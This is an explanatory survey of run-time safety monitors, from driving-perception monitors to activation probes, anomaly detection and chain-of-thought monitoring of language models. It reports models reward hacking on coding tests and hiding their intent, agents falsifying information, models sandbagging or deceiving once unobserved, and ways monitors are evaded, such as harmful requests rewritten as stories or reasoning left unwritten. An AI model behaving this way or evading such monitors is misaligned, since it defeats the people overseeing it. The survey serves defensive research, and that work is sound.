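If an engineer can guess how conditions will get worse, they can create labelled examples in advance. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They began by choosing two likely effects of bad weather, haze and blur. The haze formula mixes each pixel x with a fog colour C:

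x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only fog is left. To blur an image, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They used five levels of each effect, limiting the strongest ones to keep the images realistic, and applied all 25 combinations to 4,110 images of signs. This gave them 102,750 images in 25 sets.

Next, they measured the sign reader's accuracy on each set. It had been 98% on the clean images. They labelled the 15 sets with at least 70% accuracy as normal driving, the seven between 40% and 70% as requiring a lower top speed, and the three below 40% as requiring the car to stop or hand over to a person. Each image received the label of its set. They then trained a second network to predict the label from the image alone, and it was right on 92% of the test images. A monitor that always answered "normal" would have scored 60%.

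The result is promising, and the monitor needs nothing from the sign reader while the car is driving. But the label describes a level of degradation, not the individual sign. In haze that reduces the sign reader's accuracy to 75%, the right label is "normal driving", although the car misreads one sign in four. The 92% may also overstate how well the monitor would do on signs it has not seen. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph probably ended up in both. The monitor has also learned only about haze and blur, while a sticker on a sign could cause a misreading in perfect weather. Vardal and colleagues say that real conditions would need more factors.

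### Keeping a record for each situation

A developer can also collect real outcomes and sort them by situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this for a network that detects people and vehicles in driving images. It proposes running the network in "shadow mode", where its answers don't affect the vehicle, and counting its successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night.

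For people, let r be the number that the network found in a situation and s the number it missed. The method calculates an uncertainty u and an expected recall E:

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

E = r/(r + s + 2) + a·u

Here, a is a starting guess, normally 0.5, which counts for less as evidence accumulates. If the network has encountered only one truck on a foggy night and missed it, E is 0.33, while the plain ratio is 0. The table gives results for people in a standard driving image dataset.

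| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

An engineer who saw only the first row would not know that the network misses most people in fog at dawn. With 22 people in the last row, the true recall is between about 0.10 and 0.44 if the method's assumptions hold. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the method treats each person as a separate trial, though several may be in the same photograph.

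The record can also be used to predict recall for a different mix of conditions. If a fleet meets 80% of its pedestrians on clear days and 20% on rainy nights, the expected recall is 0.8 × 0.650 + 0.2 × 0.581 = 0.636. This is the same formula used to estimate accuracy without labels, and it also assumes that the network does as well in each situation as it did before.

When a vehicle is unsure which situation it is in, CUBICS divides the evidence between the possibilities. If rain has a probability of 80%, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. The vehicle can also be wrong about its situation. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving up to half of the clear-day results into worse conditions, which made the network look better in those conditions than it was. They conclude that such mislabelling mostly blurs the differences between situations. The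 problem looks more serious for rare situations. By their formulas, if only 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as "fog, dawn or dusk", the expected recall there would double from 0.25 to 0.51, while the stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

### A monitor with readable rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that, unlike those above, gives a reason for its alarms. It too monitors a network that detects objects in driving images. For each image, it receives the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and five measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. From images in which the network did or didn't miss an object, it learns groups of similar conditions, each with a typical example and a rule. One rule amounts to expecting missed objects on a city street on a clear night when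 the image is very dark and has little contrast.

The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can belong to a group to some degree. If d is the distance between an image's conditions and the typical example, and σ is the spread of the group, the degree of membership is 1/(1 + d²/σ²). An image whose conditions match the typical example has a membership of 1, and one at distance σ has 0.5.

Salvi and colleagues compared it with three other monitors that received the same information and one that raised alarms at random. The rates below are calculated from the shares of images they report as safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

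| Monitor | Images with a missed object that it flagged | Other images that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 39% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Random | 51% | 39% |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms because it raised few alarms of any kind. It increased safety the least of the monitors in Salvi and colleagues' figures, although they claim it increased safety more than the others. They attribute the small gain to the detector already working in conditions that suited it, which left little to improve. This explanation is hard to accept for missed objects in general, since the detector missed something in about 41% of the images. It is more plausible for dangerous misses, where the missed object is a car ahead in the vehicle's path, because there were only about a dozen. The fuzzy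 monitor caught none of these. The neural network caught 85% of them, but it also raised false alarms on 77% of all images.

The decision tree, whose branches a person can follow, caught far more errors than the neural network, which isn't readable. The results therefore don't show that readable rules detect fewer errors. None of the monitors did convincingly better than chance. Even the random monitor has a gap of 12 points between its two rates, when it should have almost none, so small differences in the table mean little. The poor results are more likely due to the information the monitors received. Weather and brightness describe the whole scene, but a detector can miss one car and find the next in the same light.

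The readable rules were more useful to the engineers. Two of the ten groups that the monitor learned predicted missed objects, and the engineers wrote into the specification that the car must not rely on the detector in those conditions. They also used the results for the other eight in a written argument that the system is safe. The study therefore found that readability helped at the design stage but did not measurably improve detection.

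### Forecasting danger to the whole system

Sharifi and colleagues built a monitor for the taxiing aircraft that forecasts only whether the aircraft will drift more than 5 metres from the centreline, so it ignores harmless errors. Their forecasting models receive the last nine seconds of the network's position estimates, the aircraft's measured distance from the limit over the same period, and facts about the scene such as cloud cover. The models produce a range of possible distances, with probabilities, for each of the next three seconds.

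The monitor can then act on the pessimistic end of that range. Suppose the middle forecast puts the aircraft 1 metre inside the limit, but the aircraft has a 5% chance of being more than 0.2 metres outside it. A monitor that uses the 95th percentile raises an alarm, because that percentile is 0.2 metres outside the limit. To train a model to predict this percentile, the designers assign a penalty of 0.95 to a forecast that is 1 metre too low and only 0.05 to one that is 1 metre too high.

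In many of 1,996 simulated taxi runs, each about 200 seconds long, the network mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres to the side for the real centreline and steered the aircraft along it. Its estimates of the aircraft's deviation from the centreline would then have stayed close to zero, as they do in normal operation. A monitor could easily miss this failure if it had only the network's output, but it would detect the failure at once from the aircraft's measured position.

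Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models by their total penalty, scaled to the size of the quantity they were predicting. At the 95th percentile, the best model for the aircraft, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, scored 0.005 for distance from the centreline and 0.158 for heading. It scored 0.098 for a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. Another model, DeepAR, received no output from the learned system and scored 0.016, 0.296 and 0.124 on the same tasks. The two models also have different designs, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the missing outputs alone. DeepAR did slightly better on the car's median forecast, at 0.204 against 0.226. The car's data consisted of only 175 short recordings, less than 1% of the amount available for the aircraft.

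The tests used later stretches of the same simulated runs that supplied the training data, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform in new conditions. The method also needs a reliable measurement of the true distance while the system is running. The aircraft gets this from GPS, and the car got it from the simulator. On an ordinary road, the car would need another way to measure its position in the lane, and if that were easy, it could use that measurement to steer.

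### When the learned system keeps changing

Developers often retrain a learned system after they have tested its monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that improving the driver does not always make a monitored car safer. They saved a network that drives a simulated car at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, which contains no machine learning. The monitor tracks obstacles with a laser scanner and brakes when one is too close for the car's speed.

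Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed each run with the monitor switched on and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm and had no effect, so in this experiment the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, which gives:

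crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

These are the results for three of the versions in scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. The monitor's coverage would have had to stay at 0.66 or above for the car to be no less safe. With the monitor, the fifth version was less safe than the second at all four traffic levels, though still safer than the first.

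A developer who measured the coverage only with the second version and reused it for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%. Averaged over the traffic levels, the developer would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version with the monitor, but the actual rate was 0.174.

The experiment followed only one training run, of a network that drove far worse than any car on the road. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect can occur, not that it is common. But because it can occur, a safety argument can't rely on testing the monitor once, testing each new version of the learned system separately and multiplying the results. Developers have to test the two together after every change, which takes much more driving.

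## Monitoring a network's internal activity without a readable explanation

A learned system's activations can differ between safe and unsafe cases even when its outputs look alike. A monitor with access to the network can use that difference even if nobody knows what the activations mean. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. The developer collects requests that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the language model and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle. This gives a list of numbers, or vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each token's vector x by a vector of weights w, averages the results over the n tokens and adds a constant b:

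s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns s into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number is above a threshold.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and take a request of three tokens with activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3). The products w·x are 0, 5 and 1, which average 2, so s = 1 and σ(s) = 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor raises an alarm.

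To find the weights, a computer calculates a penalty for each labelled request, which is −ln σ(s) if the request is harmful and −ln(1 − σ(s)) if it is harmless. An output of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 on a harmful request and 1.31 on a harmless one. The computer adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the total penalty. The developer then sets the threshold using other labelled requests, for instance at a level that only 1% of the harmless ones exceed. Both steps work without anyone knowing what the two activations represent.

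Probes add little computation because the language model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text-reading model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

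### Activation patterns in perception networks

A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, but an earlier type of monitor needs only examples of normal operation. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built one for image classifiers in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Each neuron in the monitored layers outputs either zero or a positive number, so they recorded only whether it was off or on. After training the network, they ran the training images through it again and stored, for each class, the on-off patterns of the correctly classified images. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons. If the only stored pattern for that class is 0110 and γ is 1, the monitor accepts 0111 but flags 1111.

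One of their networks, which read handwritten digits, misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The rates below are calculated from their figures for flagged and misclassified images.

| γ | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues also built a monitor for stop signs. At γ = 3 it flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. They don't give the network's error rate for stop signs alone, so it is unclear how many errors the monitor missed.

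Later monitors record more than whether each neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes monitors that store each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that counts how many neurons fall outside their normal bounds, and notes that the methods it reviews give little guidance on which layer to monitor.

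These monitors partly answer a criticism by Guérin and colleagues that checks for unfamiliar inputs behave the same for a good network and a bad one. Cheng's monitor depends on the network because it stores activity patterns only from images the network classified correctly. Still, the network can be right when a pattern is unfamiliar, or wrong when it is familiar.

### Probes compared with models that read the text

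*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with text-reading monitors, which are language models that classify a conversation from its words alone. The task was to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations generated by another model, and tested them on six other datasets, some of which contained real medical and mental-health material.

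At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text-reading monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a million times less computation. They conclude that neither is accurate enough to be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probe as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% or more is tolerable because a monitor that uses more computation checks what the probe flags. Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

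Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the false positive rates that matter in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and with the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 18.9%.

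In *AgentDecept*, the deceptive agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of the agents' actions. Such a probe can't detect anything that Gemini computed but left no trace of in its text or actions.

#### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then tested them on other kinds of data. One test set contained harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. In another, a language model had rewritten the requests as stories. The table compares three probes with two Gemini models that read the text.

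| Monitor | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, several turns | Missed, rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
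| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

The plain linear probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in long prompts because it averages over every token. In the invented example above, the three tokens had an average product of 2. If the prompt also contained 97 tokens with a product of 0, the average would fall to 0.06 and σ(s) would fall from 0.73 to 0.28, well below the threshold. A probe that uses the highest score in the prompt avoids this, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score that triggers a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Training a probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute.

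Kramár and colleagues combined all the tests into one error score, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Their selected probe scored 2.64%, while the language models Flash and Flash Lite scored 2.04% and 3.71%. Another of their probes scored 2.50%, which is also worse than Flash, although they say it outperformed all the language models. The probe's advantage is its cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower.

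They also combined a probe with Flash. The probe decided cases where its score was very high or very low, and Flash decided the rest. The combination had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini.

#### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe uses activations from every layer and updates its score with each new token, so it can stop an answer partway through. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past the model's safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. A text-reading classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better and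 flagged fewer harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. Scores from the probe and the text-reading classifier were also less correlated than scores from two text-reading classifiers. The probe seems to pick up signals that the text readers don't use, even though it learned from labels produced by a text-reading classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average using the test data, which may slightly inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

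In December 2025, Anthropic ran a two-stage monitor on real Claude traffic. A probe of the model's internal activity passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a text-reading classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier Anthropic system that ran a text-reading classifier on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

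Anthropic paid people to attack the two-stage system, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Attacks on the earlier system, which read all the text, found two in 226,000. These counts are too small to show that the new system is safer, but they give no sign that it is weaker.

#### Where activations can add information

A good enough reader can find a request for help with a cyberattack in the text, so reading activations mainly reduces the compute needed to detect it. But activations also depend on the network's learned weights, which a monitor that has only the text lacks. This may explain why probes did better than transcript readers in the sandbagging experiments described earlier.

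### Do interpreted features detect more?

Researchers have tried to make activations readable with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. It approximates the vector y as

y ≈ Dh

where each column of D is a feature and h gives the strength of each one. Most entries of h are zero. A researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label, such as "question marks". A probe can then use h in place of y.

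In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helps a monitor detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected a probe limited to a few features to ignore accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, and so work better on new kinds of prompt. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some test prompts used new tricks to get past a model's refusals, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction.

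A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on new ones. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training prompts well. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues then retrained the autoencoder on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also found that the features lost some of the relevant information in the activations. When they trained a plain probe on activations rebuilt from the features, its performance on new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A standard autoencoder estimates all the feature strengths in one quick pass, and its errors are largest when features tend to occur together, as they often do in real networks.

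The readable features did help expose unintended differences in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because the harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, so the plain probe also benefited from the features.

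#### Replies to the comparison

Sam Marks, who has worked on these methods, replied that the experiment provides little evidence about sparse autoencoders themselves. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use. One of the original researchers answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that it counts against sparse autoencoders if they can't do this and plain probes can.

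Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has data that separates the danger from whatever usually accompanies it. In one of his experiments, researchers identified gender features in a classifier and removed their influence without labelled data on gender. But he acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the experiment less convincing.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that sparse-autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to simpler methods gave no consistent gain. The study also found that simpler methods could uncover accidental patterns in the data about as well. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the study, had earlier published a favourable account of the same approach, which they revised when their results became more negative. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, likewise found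 that plain probes detected deception better than these features did.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a counterexample. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained probes to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. It couldn't train them on real customer data, so it used invented messages, many of them in Japanese. Probes that used sparse-autoencoder features found more of the personal details in real messages than plain probes did. Goodfire suggests that its result may differ from others because the invented messages were very different from the real ones.

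A small text-reading classifier, trained on the same artificial messages as the feature-based probe, matched it on one measure and beat it on another. This weakens the case for trying features when training data is artificial. The task, marking the exact words that contained personal data, is also quite different from judging whether a whole conversation is dangerous.

### Checking whether behaviour has its normal cause

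Fitting a linear probe requires labelled examples of the danger, and for some dangers none exist. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would not need such examples. Its monitor would use an explanation of the network's normal behaviour that no person needs to read.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Normally, the model predicts an image of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in place. But it might predict the same image through a different computation, because it predicts that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake.

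ARC's plan has two steps. The first is to find a formal explanation of how the model's weights produce the usual prediction on a set of trusted examples. The second is to check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction on a new input. Let f(x) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the monitor must work out how much of the difference

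f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the normal causes. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the new value is 0.9. If the explanation accounts for 0.6 of the difference of 0.7, the case looks normal. If it accounts for only 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm.

Unlike a check for unfamiliar inputs, this method should raise an alarm when a model processes an ordinary input in an unusual way, but not when it processes a strange input in the usual way. ARC hopes it could catch a model that behaves well during training because it is being tested and later gives deliberately false answers. The method would also flag harmless behaviour that has a new cause, so someone would still have to investigate the alarms.

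In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" for this purpose, and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations for real models would be impossible. It therefore suggested an easier test. Researchers train a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently, and then check whether a monitor can identify the inputs that activate the backdoor. Because the researchers installed the backdoor, they already know which inputs those are.

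#### What experiments have found

Experiments so far have used statistical substitutes for ARC's explanation. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when the prompt began with "Bob". The monitor had to detect when a model switched to the unreliable rule, without any examples of that behavior.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the monitor collects the outputs of probes at every layer into a vector x. From Alice's easy questions it calculates the mean μ of these vectors and a matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. It then scores each new case by its Mahalanobis distance:

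√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance is large when a combination of values is unusual, even if each value is ordinary. Suppose two layers' outputs each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Outputs of 2 and 2 have a distance of about 2.1, while 2 and −2 have a distance of about 8.9, because the two outputs usually have similar values. The researchers tested the monitor on hard questions because in practice people may be able to check only the answers to easy questions, which are used to define normal behaviour.

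Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such scores and kinds of internal data in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some were good at separating the two ways of answering on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but need improvement before high-stakes use.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a newer version that compares how the model's outputs on two inputs depend on its weights. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a small change to the weights that affects one case would also affect another. If a new output has little connection of this kind to any trusted example, the monitor treats its cause as abnormal. This is closer to ARC's idea than measuring whether activations look unusual, but it still doesn't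 provide a formal explanation of the behaviour.

All these methods depend on the trusted examples. If the model was already behaving deceptively in some of them, the monitor would learn to treat deception as normal.

### When a probe tracks the wrong thing

The main objection to probes is that they may detect something that only correlates with danger. If Smith and colleagues had not noticed the question marks, their probe could have learned to treat questions as harmless. Such a probe would have scored well on held-out prompts from the same two collections but missed harmful questions in use.

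A correlation is enough for an alarm, but the alarm can become unreliable when the correlation changes, for example because users phrase requests differently, attackers learn what triggers the alarm, or the developer retrains the model. Testing on held-out examples from the original data can't detect such a change, because those examples contain the same correlation.

One response is to test the probe on data that differs from its training data in known ways. Kramár and colleagues did this and found that their selected probe missed 3% of the harmful requests in long prompts but 42% of those rewritten as stories. A developer who had tested it only on long prompts would have trusted it far too much. Such tests can find a false correlation only if the new data breaks it, and nobody can test every kind of data that might occur.

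Another response is to change the activations and observe what the model does. To remove the direction w that a probe uses, a researcher replaces each activation vector x with

x′ = x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w

In the earlier example, the token with activation (3, 1) had a product of 5 with w, and w·w is also 5. Subtracting w gives (1, 2), whose product with w is 0. If removing the direction for "harmful request" makes the model stop refusing such requests, its refusals probably depended on that direction or something closely tied to it.

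A participant in the online discussion with Marks reported that directions from linear probes classify well but often fail this kind of test, and that the difference between the average activations of the two groups works better for changing behaviour. This is weak evidence, but a probe can classify well and still fail the test, because it needs only a direction that separates the cases, and the model may not use that direction.

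A failed intervention is therefore strong evidence against a developer's claim that a probe shows why a model refused, but the probe can still be useful as an alarm if it keeps working on new data. Even a probe that passes the intervention test can be a poor alarm, because the model's own representation of "harmful request" may be wrong, and a probe that tracks it accurately will repeat the model's mistakes.

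### Translating activations into text

Translating the information inside a network into words could help a person or a text-reading monitor use it. One approach is to label the features of a sparse autoencoder automatically. In the standard procedure, described by Smith and colleagues, a language model receives texts that activate a feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and writes a description of what the feature responds to. It then uses the description to predict how strongly each of a set of new texts will activate the feature. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths measures how good the description is.

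A monitor can be given the labels of the features that a conversation activates. Averaging label quality over all features can make these labels look better than they are, because a few badly described features may be active much of the time. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. They also found that weak activations often don't match a feature's description, so a list of labels can suggest a topic that isn't present.

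A more direct approach is to train a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations in plain language. A reviewer might ask whether the activations represent the first model's answer as likely to be wrong. The second model's reply may sound just as fluent when it is a guess as when it is based on the activations, so the developer has to test it on cases with known answers.

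A text translation of a network's activations, like any explanation computed from them, adds no information and can lose a great deal, though it can help a monitor that can only read text. Goodfire compared two ways of using the same small language model to find personal data. The model scored 51% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when prompted for an answer, while a probe on its internal features scored 96%. The model's activations contained information that its written answers did not convey.

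This favours a probe over a translation when the developer can define the danger and label examples of it. A translation could be more useful for problems that nobody thought to label. A probe for cyberattacks produces only a score for cyberattacks, whereas a list of active features might include something unexpected, as it did with the question marks. The developer can therefore use translation to find new things to monitor, then collect examples and fit a probe for each one.

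## How much written reasoning adds to detection

Any monitor that reads text can use a language model's chain of thought directly, because the model writes it in something close to ordinary language. How much more the monitor detects as a result depends on the property it monitors and on how much of its reasoning the model writes down.

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

The monitor is usually a second language model with written instructions. It receives the task, the first model's chain of thought and perhaps its actions, and returns a score for how suspicious the run looks. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used a typical set-up to test whether a hint in the prompt had determined a model's answer. GPT-5-nano, a small model, received the prompt with the hint, the full chain of thought, the final answer and a short description of how the hint was inserted. It judged whether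 the first model would probably have answered differently without the hint, and returned a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1.

The operator then picks a threshold, as with a probe, and the right one depends on how much disruption an alarm causes. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the operator can easily have the model try again, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

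GPT-5-nano was told that there was a hint and roughly what it looked like. Nobody can tell a monitor in operation which sentence in a long prompt might sway the agent, so detection rates from hint experiments are probably optimistic.

### Why reasoning can reveal what actions do not

When developers train a reasoning model, they normally reward the final answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded. The chain of thought can therefore contain things they would have penalised in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, necessity and habit (which they call "propensity"), to expect the model to write such things down.

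On hard enough tasks, a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, must write down some of its working. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and it can get from the top back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Suppose a network has 50 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before, the network needs at least ten passes through the stack and must write something after each of the first nine. Real layers don't correspond so neatly to steps, but the limit exists for any Transformer of this kind.

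Habit covers everything a model writes without needing to. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, although they could presumably have exploited it without writing that. This habit helps a monitor, but a change in training can weaken it. For example, if developers penalise long chains of thought to save computing time, the model may learn to skip the revealing steps. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far is due to models needing to write out their reasoning and how much is due to habit.

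Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning to complete a task, the incriminating part may not appear in the text. Bürger and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that cheats on coding tests without writing down a plan to cheat. Some dangerous actions also take very little thought. For example, an agent can delete a database with one command. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe risks require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead, but they treat this as an open question.

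OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the argument from necessity on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary software job and a private instruction to solve a hard mathematics problem along the way without the monitor noticing. It chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that Astra could not solve them without writing. A monitor with the whole transcript, told to look for unrelated mathematics, detected the side task every time. This supports the argument, but mathematics stands out in a coding transcript and the monitor had been told what to look for. A harmful plan that resembles the assigned work would be harder to spot.

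### Three monitor scopes

Researchers measure what the reasoning contributes by giving monitors different parts of the same transcript.

| Monitor | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | The task, the agent's commands and their results, the final output | The chain of thought |
| Reasoning-only | The task and the chain of thought | The commands, their results and the final output |
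| Full-context | All of these | The activations |

The reasoning-only monitor is mainly useful for measurement. An operator who has the chain of thought nearly always has the actions too, and OpenAI's production monitor for Astra uses the full context. The relevant figure for an operator is therefore how much detection improves when moving from an action-only monitor to a full-context one.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied reasoning models that cheated on coding tasks during training. Such models often write down that they intend to cheat, and Korbak and colleagues cite the study as evidence that monitors can catch more misbehaviour from the reasoning than from the actions alone. Baker and colleagues also warned that if developers penalise these statements, the model may stop writing them and keep cheating.

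In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the comparison to a large set of tasks, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Action-only monitors did only moderately well on g-mean², and monitors given only the reasoning, without the final answer or any commands, did significantly better. Scores also tended to rise with the length of the chain of thought.

Published uplift figures don't all use the same baseline. Anwar and colleagues start from a monitor that has only the prompt. In a hypothetical example, monitors are right in 55% of cases with the prompt alone, 85% with the prompt and the reasoning, 88% with the prompt and the actions, and 90% with all three. Anwar and colleagues' definition would give an uplift of 30 percentage points, but an operator who already has the prompt and the actions would gain only 2 points from adding the reasoning.

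Some operators can't build a full-context monitor. OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that even the summaries were unreliable. In its tests of Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Where they were missing, a monitor built on them would have had only the actions.

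### Where reasoning helps most

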